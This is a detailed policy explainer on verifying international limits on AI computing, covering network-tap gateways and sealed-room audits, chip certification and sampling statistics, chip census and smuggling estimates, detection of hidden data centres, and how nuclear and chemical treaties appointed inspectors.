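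In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya writes that three decades of attempts to build mutually trusted electronics for nuclear treaties failed. His more careful working draft makes an exception for extremely minimal custom chips. The exception matters because a guarantee processor is also a small, specialised chip. But it would have to encrypt traffic, read memory and keep count across thousands of other processors, which is much more than the warhead devices did in comparing one spectrum with another. No treaty in force depended on those devices, so weak demand may have contributed to the failure as well as difficult engineering.

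The nuclear record suggests that negotiators shouldn't make an early agreement depend on a shared guarantee processor, though it doesn't prove that such a processor is impossible.

### Watching the cables instead

Cankaya's alternative is to leave the AI chips alone and watch the cables that connect them to the outside world. Governments could add the equipment to existing data centres, and each would need to trust only its own computers. It would work as follows:

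1. The owner keeps its AI servers inside a guarded perimeter, and every cable to the outside passes through a monitored gateway.
2. At the gateway, a device supplied by the verifying state reads the traffic, turns it into hashes and sends out only the hashes.
3. A passive optical splitter gives the owner a copy of everything the device sends. The owner computes the same hashes independently, to make sure that no secrets are leaving with them.
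4. The owner stores the original traffic and keeps a list of what each part of it was.
5. Later, the verifying state chooses some of the hashes at random, and the owner has to bring the matching data into a sealed room inside the data centre.
6. In the room, at least three separate computers re-run the sampled work. The owner trusts one of them, the verifying state another, and a third party the last. They check that the work gives the recorded result and follows the rules.
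7. If they agree, a short verdict leaves on a fibre that both sides can watch. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

The parts both sides have to trust are the splitter and similar components that force light to travel one way. The simplest splitter is made of glass fibres fused together so that light entering one leaves through two. It has no electronics that could hide a function, and both sides can examine it under a microscope.

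A hostile device might still leak secrets through the timing or form of its light pulses. The owner can prevent this by converting the signal to electricity and back into light, then resending it at different intervals. Another splitter then returns a copy to the verifying state's device, which checks that the owner hasn't changed the contents. Where network traffic needs random numbers, the two sides generate them together so that neither can use them to carry a message.

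The computers in the sealed room are harder to make trustworthy because they have to run large AI models. Cankaya divides the job between two machines. A fast AI chip repeats the calculation without access to the answer the owner recorded. A small, simple computer that the state trusts then compares the two answers. Nobody needs to trust the fast chip, because it can't fake a match without the recorded answer. This could help Britain and Russia in particular, since neither makes leading AI chips. They could use foreign chips for the calculation, but under Cankaya's assumptions they would still have to make the small computer at home.

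The comparison also has to be exact, because an owner could hide messages in any small differences that auditors accepted. But AI chips round numbers as they calculate, and the result can vary slightly with the order of the steps, so honest work might fail an exact check. Cankaya proposes that owners record details such as the chip type, the software version and how many requests the chip handled at once, so that auditors can reproduce the rounding. He has reproduced it exactly for Qwen3 4B, a small language model, but has not yet made the software efficient.

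### What the method asks of the parties

Cankaya's plan relies on states not wanting to be caught cheating. A government that secretly breaks the agreement has to escape detection every time, because being caught once is enough to expose it. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from exposure, is greater than the expected gain. If a state would gain 10 from a breach and lose 50 from exposure, any chance of detection above 20% should be enough to deter it. The risk of exposure won't deter a state that is ready to leave the agreement openly.

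Owners could try to smuggle data past the gateway, for example by radio or through the power supply. Cankaya considers it much more achievable to hold such leaks below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, it would take more than 250 years to smuggle out a one-terabyte model. But the same leak could carry about 20 words of text a second, which might be enough for someone secretly using a permitted model for a forbidden purpose.

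The main danger in the sealed room is a leak to the verifying state, for which Cankaya allows practically no tolerance. Its computer handles the owner's customer data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and leaking even a few bits could matter. A rival could also leak data by making its computer disagree on purpose, because each disagreement reveals one bit. The parties would have to agree how many faults to allow before treating them as suspicious.

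Innocent faults can also look like violations. If auditors re-ran 10,000 samples a day and one in 100,000 failed because of a hardware error, they would get a false alarm about every ten days. Treating each one as a violation would wreck the agreement, but if auditors dismissed every failure, a cheat could blame hardware errors. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical errors and agree in advance how to investigate failures. A comment on the LessWrong version of his draft, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, adds that the rate of false alarms limits what any such investigation could establish.

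Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the sealed room. They show mathematically that a calculation was correct and reveal nothing else about the data, so the rival's computer would never handle the owner's secrets. But they are still slow. In one demonstration that Cankaya cites, an older Nvidia chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of about 2,000 tokens (pieces of text) through a model with 13 billion parameters.

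Cankaya wants the whole system, which nobody has built yet, to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. He notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that some of the parts are already on the market. Suppliers sell passive splitters in volume, and the German stock exchange uses devices that read and timestamp traffic on fast cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that developing a demonstration gateway would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

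The system can report a violation but can't block one, so it would suit a verification-only agreement and not a ruleset. It also gives rivals no way to shut down the owner's chips. In return, the owner has to accept guards, sensors and inspections, because the method fails if someone runs an unmonitored cable out of the building.

### The difficulty with training runs

The method works best when a finished model is answering users' questions. A few hundred chips can handle a request among themselves, so the question and the answer pass through the gateway. Auditors can re-run that one exchange without disturbing anything else.

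Training is much harder to check this way. All the chips in a large run regularly exchange results, so the perimeter may have to surround the entire cluster. Training data then enters through the gateway and a model leaves much later, with little passing through in between. The owner saves the unfinished model only occasionally, so auditors checking a particular moment have to start from the last copy saved before it.

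Suppose a laboratory trains on 100,000 chips and saves a copy of the model every hour. Re-running one of those hours takes 100,000 chip-hours, so a sealed room with 300 similar chips would need two weeks to do it. Checking seven hours, or 1% of the 29-day run described earlier, would take more than three months. A room with more chips would be faster, but it would cost more and be harder to guard.

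Cankaya's other option is to monitor the links between the chips. These carry so much data that devices would probably have to sample the optical signal at random. He says it is unresolved whether the signal on those links can feasibly be split, and Amodo Design, an engineering company, is investigating this. Newer training methods might help by letting separate groups of chips work for long periods before they exchange results, so that auditors could re-run just one group's share.

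Another LessWrong reader asked whether the method would have to ban runs that span several data centres, since data leaving one site could go to unmonitored chips. The reader suggested monitoring every site in the run and matching the hashes leaving one site with those arriving at the next.

These problems limit what the method can do in the near term. An agreement about how states use finished models could rely on it sooner than one that caps training runs, but most of the proposals are for caps on training.

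### Shared security standards as a precedent

Rival governments have agreed on security standards before. The closest precedent is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip found in many computers. It stores encryption keys and can report what software the computer loaded at startup, so it resembles a simpler guarantee processor.

In 2015 the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom all voted to make the TPM 2.0 specification, written by an industry body called the Trusted Computing Group, an international standard, ISO/IEC 11889. The group's announcement, *TPM 2.0 Library Specification Approved as an ISO/IEC International Standard* (2015), lists them among 23 approving countries. The European Union has no vote of its own in such ballots, but France, Italy and the Netherlands were among the member states that voted in favour. Germany is not on the list.

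The vote shows that all these governments could accept the same technical document, but it didn't oblige any of them to trust a chip made by another. The standard lets manufacturers choose between encryption algorithms, including Chinese ones. China has still continued to write its own rules for trusted computing, including a 2023 specification based on its national algorithms SM3 and SM4. An AI chip standard could allow the same choice of algorithms, but each state would still have to trust reports from chips that used its rivals' algorithms.

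Common Criteria, an international method for evaluating the security of computer products, is closer to the certification part of the proposal. More than 30 countries have agreed to recognise certificates issued under it, including the United States, the United Kingdom and many EU members, but not China or Russia. China and Russia have both adopted the criteria as national standards, so the main rivals use much the same evaluation rules without accepting each other's results. Even among members, general recognition is mostly limited to the lower levels of assurance. A certificate for AI chips would need rivals to recognise each other's results at a very high level.

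Governments sometimes fail to agree even on the text of a standard. In 2006, members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) rejected WAPI, a Chinese security standard for wireless networks. InformationWeek reported that some members complained of intense lobbying during the five-month ballot. The engineering group behind the competing Wi-Fi standard published detailed arguments against WAPI, and China's standards body responded angrily. The same could happen in the AI chip talks if each delegation arrived with a finished national design. That is a reason to settle the specification before companies have invested heavily in rival versions.

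### The OpenMined demonstration

In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran a small experiment with the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) and the AI company Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the experiment, which tested how two organisations could run a calculation together while keeping their inputs secret from each other. Anthropic was to supply a model and the institute was to supply test questions, and neither was supposed to see the other's contribution.

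They used a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that hides data even from the computer's owner. A researcher first wrote the test program using made-up versions of the model and the questions. Both organisations then inspected the program and signed it. Once hardware attestation confirmed that the approved software was running, each side sent its data in encrypted form to an Nvidia H100 in Microsoft's cloud. Only the researcher who started the test received the results, and the operators then shut the enclave down and erased what was left.

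Agreeing on the program and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. The machines took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The participants spent the rest deciding what to approve, and they asked for a simpler way to see what the system guaranteed.

In the 2024 test, Anthropic used GPT-2, a public model from 2019, in place of its own, and the institute used five rows from a public set of biology questions. The researcher could see the model's design throughout. Trask and colleagues left the problems of large groups of chips for later work, including the risk that secrets leak through the timing of messages between chips. The nonprofit OpenMined acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, a later post about its software, that the 2024 test had missed its central goal because neither side had real secrets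 at stake.

A second test in 2026 came closer, because this time the model and the questions were both genuinely private. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind let outside evaluators, including Singapore's AI Safety Institute, test one of its smaller Gemini models with confidential questions. According to the paper, the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the questions. But the enclave was in Google's own cloud, so the evaluators had to trust that its protections would hold against Google.

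Both tests depended on hardware that the participants already trusted. In the first, Nvidia and Microsoft ran the services that checked that the enclave was genuine. Trask and colleagues point out that other organisations could run those services, but participants would still have to trust those organisations and the chip itself. That trust was reasonable for a British institute and an American company, but China would have to trust the American manufacturer that its regulator had summoned over the H20.

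In *AI Verification* (2026), Ben Harack argues that governments and companies could use the OpenMined approach at scale today for commercial models. He doesn't think it would protect state secrets, because the companies that developed the technology didn't design it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. For those secrets, he suggests a neutral data centre overseen by both sides, where a state could prove that its hashed records were true without revealing them. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme that pairs such a centre with specialised monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres.

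The neutral centre would do much the same job as Cankaya's sealed rooms, with one site to guard instead of many. But states would have to send their most valuable data out of their own buildings, whereas Cankaya prefers that even encrypted copies stay there. Neither test has shown which arrangement a rival government would accept, since no rival governments took part and nobody tried to break in.

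## Checking factories, chips and data centres

A trusted design is useful only if factories build it faithfully and owners don't tamper with the chips. Aarne and Petrie describe three ways for a state to get certified chips that give false reports. It could corrupt the manufacturing, divert finished chips to a secret site and open them there, or tamper with them inside a known data centre. It could also build a secret cluster from uncertified chips. Inspectors' ability to catch any of this depends largely on how many chips the state needs to cheat.

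### From the factory to the data centre

Aarne and Petrie concentrate on the guarantee processor, since a false report has to come from there. Their checks would run as follows:

1. An international body locks the factory's machines to the agreed design. Making any other chip on them requires approval from one of its representatives.
2. Cameras and resident staff, perhaps one person from each major bloc, watch production. Employees go through background checks for links to intelligence agencies.
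3. Someone other than the manufacturer tests every guarantee processor. A random draw decides which testing site receives each one, so a corrupt factory can't steer bad chips to a corrupt tester.
4. Parts travel between sites in packaging that shows whether anyone has opened it.
5. Inspectors take a small sample of finished devices, for example one in 1,000. They feed them unexpected inputs, try to open them to see whether they disable themselves, and compare detailed images of the chips with the design.
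6. Another random draw decides which devices each customer gets. A registry records who owns them and, ideally, where they are.
7. Inspectors later visit the data centres and examine randomly chosen devices for signs of tampering.

To defeat these checks, an attacker would have to alter the machines while resident staff watched, rig the draw that assigns chips to testers, corrupt a testing site, and then hope that the final sample missed the bad devices. Aarne and Petrie think this would be extremely difficult even for a few chips, and that a cheat would look for an easier route. They would also pay teams, including intelligence agencies, to try to corrupt production, and would publish the procedures, which the most likely attackers, the member states, would know anyway.

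That confidence is reasonable for crude changes to a chip, but less so for the kind of alteration described earlier, which even an electron microscope could barely detect. Several layers of checking add little if they would all miss the same flaw.

Inspectors would also have to confirm that chip plants weren't secretly making uncertified AI chips. They would have few plants to check, since TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, by a United Nations estimate. Outside testing has some precedent. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, US rules from January 2026 require chipmakers to submit chips to an independent laboratory, which confirms that they are no faster than reported. But measuring a chip's speed is much easier than showing that it has no hidden function.

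### What a sample can catch

Suppose that *n* devices in a production run are compromised and inspectors test a random share *p* of the whole run. The chance that they draw at least one compromised device is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Aarne and Petrie suggest carrying out the most expensive steps, such as detailed imaging, on only part of the sample. The table assumes that inspectors image a tenth of the sample.

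| Compromised devices | Chance that one is in the 1-in-1,000 sample | Chance that one is among those imaged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |

(A footnote in Aarne and Petrie's report describes the formula as the chance of drawing *no* compromised device. That chance is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or 37% for 1,000 devices. Their figure of 63% for catching at least one is correct.)

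The arithmetic assumes that the draw is truly random, that the factory can't predict it or swap the chosen devices, and that the test always reveals the flaw. The last assumption is the weakest. If a test finds the flaw only half the time, the chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices falls from 63% to 39%, and it reaches 95% only when the batch has about 6,000.

Sampling works well against a state that wants to break a limit on training. By the earlier arithmetic, even 10,000 chips would need about 290 days for a run of 10²⁶ operations. A cheating state would therefore need thousands of compromised devices, and random allocation means it would have to compromise more than it needs. If State A buys 900,000 devices and State B buys 300,000 from the same production run, B will receive about a quarter of the compromised ones. To end up with 10,000, B would have to compromise 40,000,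 and the chance that at least one is imaged would rise to 98%.

Sampling barely helps against theft. Aarne and Petrie warn that one compromised device may be enough to take a powerful model out of the protected system, and the sample would catch that device only once in a thousand attempts. Inspectors would have to test 95% of all devices to have a 95% chance of finding it, and devices that self-destruct during testing can't be sold. Random allocation doesn't solve the problem either, because if State B's agents compromised ten devices, B would have a 94% chance of receiving at least one.

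Protection against theft has to come from the building instead. Under Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, guards search people for storage drives, and the outside connections are so slow that copying a model through them would take decades. These measures are meant to contain AI systems, but they would also hinder a human thief with a compromised chip.

The sample itself is affordable. For a million devices at $30,000 each, testing one in 1,000 would use up at most $30 million of hardware, or 0.1% of the total value.

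### Inspections after installation

The same formula applies to tampering in the data centre. Suppose inspectors examine one in 1,000 of State A's 900,000 chips every month, which is about 30 a day. If the state has opened 100 of them, the inspectors have a 10% chance of picking at least one in any month and a 70% chance over a year. This assumes that the state can't repair or replace an opened device before inspectors examine it.

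Allen's *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives cites a December 2024 investigation by The Information, a technology news site, into how smugglers deceived inspectors. When they heard that an inspection was coming, they copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other equipment. A certified chip would be harder to impersonate because inspectors could use its signing key to check its identity. With uncertified chips, inspectors may have only labels and paperwork to check, so they should give as little notice as possible.

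Aarne and Petrie suggest other ways to make tampering harder to hide. Devices could record when they were switched off, and owners would have to explain the gaps. Tamper-resistant cameras could watch the racks without revealing what the chips were computing. Owners would send failed devices to a trusted site for destruction, which would make it harder to pass off a diverted chip as a broken one.

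The registry also matters for enforcement. If an owner stops reporting, other governments can't respond unless they know whose chips have gone silent.

### Auditing a year of computation

Auditors can check a random sample of the chips' work, for example by re-running it in the sealed rooms described earlier. If a share *v* of the work breaks the rules, the chance that *n* random checks all miss it is (1 − *v*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *v* is about 3/*n*. So if 300 checks find no violations, auditors can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the work breaks the rules.

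This means that if violations had exceeded 1%, a clean result would have turned up less than 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% chance that the state is honest.

The number of checks needed depends on how much computing a state does. At the rates used earlier, State A's 900,000 chips perform about 1.1 × 10²⁸ useful operations a year. A secret run of 10²⁶ operations would be 0.9% of that, and auditors would need about 340 clean checks to rule it out. They would need only about 115 in State B, which has a third as many chips. Under a stricter limit of 10²⁴ operations per run, they would need about 34,000 in State A.

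These figures rest on several assumptions:

- Each check covers an equal amount of computing.
- Auditors choose the pieces at random, after the owner has committed to its records.
- Re-running a piece of work always exposes a violation. If it does so only half the time, auditors need twice as many checks.
- There are no failures at all. A single failure raises the upper limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, even if the auditors later blame faulty hardware.
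- The records cover every chip the state has.

The size of each piece matters too. If each piece is an hour's work by 100 chips, a sealed room with 300 similar chips could re-run 340 pieces in about five days. That is realistic for a model answering users' questions. The same room would need about 13 years to re-run 340 hour-long pieces of the 100,000-chip training run described earlier, so random checks don't solve the problem of auditing training.

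### Chips already sold

When an agreement took effect, millions of uncertified chips would already be in use. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chipmakers' records and any government registries. They expect it to cover nearly all of these chips, because a fairly small number of multinational companies hold most of them and export rules already require those companies to keep records.

The first step is to work out how many chips exist. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, estimates Nvidia's chip sales from the company's revenue and prices. It then compares the estimate with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped four million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) and three million of the newer Blackwell chips by October 2025.

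Finding the chips is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* cites Epoch's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Public information links 15.7 million of them to a particular company. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. The paper supposes that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also isn't enough to tell which building it is in, and Epoch's public catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips.

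Governments could demand records that the public never sees, but they could also make companies falsify them. Ordinary purchasing records can be misleading even without government interference. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a US nonprofit, reports that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted American chips in about six months. Sellers often included such chips in large orders with many other products, which made the purchases hard to spot.

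Once the parties have found a chip, they could recall it and add a guarantee processor, though Aarne and Petrie are hopeful about this for only some of the stock. Or they could leave the chip as it is, register it, and limit the size of the cluster it belongs to. With a ceiling of 1,000 uncertified chips per cluster, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take nearly eight years. Inspectors would have to check that owners weren't linking small clusters together. Where no check is good enough, *How to Catch a GPU* proposes switching the chips off and verifying that they stay off.

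Aarne and Petrie would set a low threshold for registration because keeping a list is cheap and a chip that seems harmless now may later prove useful for dangerous work. They would probably exempt gaming hardware and other consumer chips. Astral Codex Ten reports Plan A's estimate that someone would have to link 5–10% of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model, which no government could do secretly. As technology improved, the parties would have to renegotiate which chips and clusters the rules cover.

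### Plan A's estimates

Plan A estimates that the United States and China could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips. Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote parts of the plan, explains that most AI chips are in data centres that use as much electricity as entire power plants produce, so they are hard to hide. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The planners expect that a secret project using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

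Smuggling is the best reason to doubt the figure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), published a little over two months before Plan A, estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about two million. For the figure to hold, the United States could miss only about 30,000 of them. Even if it accounted for every legally acquired chip, it would have to find more than 95% of the smuggled ones, and customer records trace a chip only as far as the buyer who diverted it.

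Epoch's range is wide because most of the evidence comes from smugglers who were caught. An earlier estimate by CNAS (2025) had a similarly wide range, from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median of 140,000. Many of these chips may be in large Chinese data centres that satellites can see, and Beijing could declare the chips. But then the 98.5% would depend partly on Beijing's honesty, which the plan is supposed to make unnecessary.

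The threat from missing chips also depends on who owns them. If each chip counts as one H100, 1.5% of the world's 20.2 million is about 300,000. These would pose little threat if they were spread across many owners. If they were all in China, they would make up about 15% of its stock and could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in ten days.

One critic who replied to the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan argued that researchers might discover a learning method so efficient that a dangerous system could run on modest hardware, in which case watching large data centres would not be enough. Another commenter thought this unlikely because about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on having a lot of compute. If the first critic is right, the hidden 1.5% becomes dangerous much sooner than the planners expect, even if the count is accurate.

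Astral Codex Ten also says that the monitoring equipment would take one to two years to prepare. The blog's author has recommended grants to organisations developing it, so he knows the work but is not a neutral judge. Harack and colleagues, as noted earlier, estimated about five years. The estimates may differ partly because they expect different things to be in place at the start. Astral Codex Ten concedes that cryptographic controls might not be ready in time and that cruder off-switches might have to be used until they are.

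The costs are rough guesses too. Astral Codex Ten suggests that Plan A's rules might raise chip prices by "a few percent". Cankaya estimates the upfront cost of optical taps on the links inside a data centre at 0.2–1.5% of the cost of the whole facility, or $20 million to $150 million for a $10 billion site. That doesn't include the rest of Plan A's monitoring.

### Finding hidden data centres

*How to Catch a GPU* examines how well various methods can find smaller and smaller data centres. The last two columns of the table add estimates of how long each site would take to break a limit, assuming the chip speeds used earlier.

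| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 290 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 79 years | 290 days |

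Satellites can usually find the largest of these sites, because their cooling towers stand out on a building of about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has ordinary-looking equipment, and one with 100 has no distinctive features. Under a limit of 10²⁶ operations, the sites that satellites miss are mostly too slow to matter, unless a state can link dozens of them. Under a limit of 10²⁴, a state could break the agreement in less than a year with the chips in one shipping container. The paper reviews proposals with limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, so some are much easier to police than others.

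The threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents comes from a single study, in which Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program to find data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Intelligence agencies may have better images, but the study didn't test sites that anyone was trying to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* does not rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though it describes the upper end as difficult to hide.

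Other methods need cooperation from the state under suspicion. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but a government can close its airspace. Electricity records show large, steady loads, but they come from utilities that the government may control. Many innocent sites also have such loads, including smelters and the 137 known cryptocurrency mines in the United States. Satellites can operate without permission, and their images can be used to check owners' claims about known sites. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found inconsistencies between the images and the companies' announcements for two data centres.

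Baker and colleagues regard satellite images as a supplement and build their scheme from six "layers" of verification. Three use equipment: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three use people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Ideally each layer could verify an agreement by itself, so the scheme would still work if one failed.

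However, a state that wants to cheat will look for the method least likely to be caught. Suppose it would have a 95% chance of being caught if it falsified a declared training run, 90% if it hid work in a declared data centre, and 40% if it built a secret data centre. It would build the secret data centre, and spending more on auditing declared work wouldn't raise the 40% chance of catching it. *How to Catch a GPU* similarly concludes that the search for hidden sites is the part most likely to fail as limits become stricter.

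Several layers of checks together should work better than any one alone. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies would each miss a secret site half the time, and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it one time in eight. But smaller sites employ fewer people who might talk, and a small, loyal staff could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. If those two always failed together, the chance of all three missing the site would be one in four.

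### The part left to intelligence agencies

Aarne and Petrie expect governments to use their intelligence agencies whatever the agreement says about inspectors. Agencies could watch a rival's AI researchers for sudden changes in behaviour that suggest a secret project. They could look for unexplained new buildings or converted factories, investigate companies that might be fronts, and try to penetrate the rival's own agencies and armed forces. Agencies have an advantage over a registry because they can start with the people who might want to cheat rather than with the chips.

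The checks would also have to cover what public researchers can't see. Epoch AI estimated that in early 2025 its public data covered 10–20% of the world's computing power in clusters of AI chips, but only about 2% of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China. IFP, a US think tank, recommends that American agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without another country's cooperation. The United States could use these methods whether or not it signed an agreement. The European Union would depend on what its members' agencies, or the US government, chose to share.

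Baker and colleagues note that this work has precedents and may not need the other side's consent, but that it is adversarial, hard for third parties to check, and may not be effective. Aarne and Petrie cite a nuclear case that illustrates the problem, Operation Outside the Box, in which Israel bombed a building in Syria in 2007 that it had identified as a secret reactor. The intelligence was good enough for Israel to act on, but inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency reached the site only after the reactor had been destroyed.

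An agency that finds a secret data centre may refuse to reveal how it knows, and the accused government can then call the claim a fabrication. For ambiguous evidence, Baker and colleagues suggest a series of escalating responses. The accuser could first ask for clarification, then begin a focused investigation, demand more intrusive checks, or insist that particular clusters stop work temporarily. Most of these steps need the accused state's cooperation, and an on-site investigation needs inspectors that the state will admit.

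## How earlier treaties appointed inspectors

Governments have negotiated for more than sixty years over who may inspect their secret sites. Under some treaties, each party sends its own citizens, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to check each other's missiles. Under others, including those on nuclear material and chemical weapons, an international body employs the inspectors. The host state has a say in which inspectors come under both kinds of treaty.

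### Inspectors sent by the rival

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required Washington and Moscow to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its inspection protocol, available from FAS (the Federation of American Scientists), set out how each government would get its inspectors accepted:

1. Within a day of the treaty taking effect, each government sent the other its lists of proposed inspectors. A list could have up to 200 names, and every inspector had to be a citizen of the country that sent them.
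2. The host had 20 days to respond.
3. Within 30 days of receiving a list, the host gave the people it had accepted visas valid for at least two years.
4. Either government could propose new names later by the same procedure.

The protocol kept separate lists for short-term visitors and for inspectors who would live beside a missile factory. The host could refuse a resident simply as "unacceptable". It had to confirm its agreement to each visitor, but the protocol gave it no such general right to refuse them. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, made the distinction clearer. In the text available from FAS, a host needed a specific reason to refuse a visitor but not a resident. The stricter treatment of residents is understandable, since they had months to learn a factory's routines or recruit an informant.

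The host could also have an inspector removed from the list later if the inspector had broken the inspection rules, had ever committed a crime on the host's territory, or had once been expelled from it. The host decided whether any of these grounds applied, and if one did, the inspector had to leave the country immediately.

Inspectors had most of the immunities of diplomats. The host couldn't prosecute them, search their homes or read their papers. But its escorts controlled where they went. Resident inspectors could travel up to 50 kilometres from the factory, but only for leisure and with permission. Visiting inspectors couldn't take photographs themselves, so an escort took them on request with the inspectors' own instant camera, and each side kept a print.

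Under the protocol, inspectors needed only their own government's permission to disclose what they learned, so a Soviet inspector could report everything to Moscow. The Americans therefore had to protect their secrets by limiting what inspectors could see, mainly to spaces and objects large enough to contain a banned missile.

### The factory gates at Votkinsk and Magna

Short visits could cover missile bases, but each side also wanted to be sure that the other wasn't building new missiles. From June 1988, the Soviet Union kept thirty inspectors outside the Hercules factory at Magna, Utah, which had made the American Pershing II missile (Lifflander, 2012, *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*). The Americans chose to monitor the Soviet plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, which had been closed to foreigners until then.

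Votkinsk was the harder case because it had made the banned SS-20 and was still making the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a similar-looking stage, and missiles left the plant in closed canisters. Soviet officials had to declare every shipment large and heavy enough to contain a banned missile. Without needing to enter the factory, the Americans could then weigh and measure the shipment, take an image through the canister wall, and look inside a canister eight times a year.

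The X-ray imaging led to a serious dispute in March 1990, when Soviet officials sent three missiles out of the plant without letting the Americans use their new machine. The Soviets argued that the two sides had not fully agreed on how to operate it. The United States protested, the governments settled the procedure soon afterwards, and the inspectors stayed at the plant.

The treaty met its main goal. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* counts 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missile systems destroyed. According to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (2019), the Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20s in May 1991, and an American and a Soviet officer signed the inspection report together.

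The system also survived the break-up of the Soviet Union. Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine agreed among themselves how to share the inspections of American sites, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2012), a research website. But national teams become cumbersome as more states join. Two states each have to approve one set of inspectors, but if five states all inspected one another, each would have to approve four sets, or 20 in total.

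The right to inspect under the INF Treaty ended in 2001. The treaty collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile that it had developed after inspections ended.

### Inspectors employed by an international body

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its procedure for appointing inspectors has changed little since 1961, when its memorandum *The Agency's Inspectorate* gave host states 30 days to accept or refuse each proposed inspector. The IAEA's model agreement with states, from the early 1970s, keeps that rule. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) appoints inspectors in a similar way under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

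| | INF Treaty | IAEA model agreement | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes inspectors | The rival government | The IAEA's Director General | The OPCW's staff |
| Time for the host to answer | 20 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Reasons for refusing | Not needed for residents | Not needed | Optional |
| Withdrawing acceptance later | On listed grounds, with immediate effect | At any time | At any time, taking effect after 30 days |
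| Visas | At least two years | As quickly as possible, with no minimum length | At least two years |
| Immunities | Most of those of diplomats | Those needed for the work | Most of those of diplomats |
| Escorts | Control the inspectors' movements | May accompany but not delay them | May accompany but not delay them |

Under the IAEA's model agreement, the Director General can appoint only inspectors the host state has accepted, so a state can hold up an appointment by never replying. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 30 days of silence counts as acceptance. The IAEA later adopted a similar rule in its Additional Protocol, a stricter agreement that most states have since joined, though it gives them three months to object. According to NTI's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021), these states also agree to issue multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year.

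The Chemical Weapons Convention also bars a host from removing anyone from an inspection team once it has received notice of the inspection, so the host can't wait to see who is coming and then remove the best specialist. The IAEA's model agreement has no such rule, even though the agency normally sends the inspectors' names at least a day ahead and often a week.

Neither body can easily stop a host from refusing one inspector after another. If a host rejects a proposed inspector on the thirtieth day, then does the same with five immediate replacements, it has delayed the appointment by half a year without missing a deadline. The head of either body can refer the problem to a council of member governments, but neither text sets a limit on refusals. Because hosts need not give reasons, they can exclude a whole nationality without admitting it.

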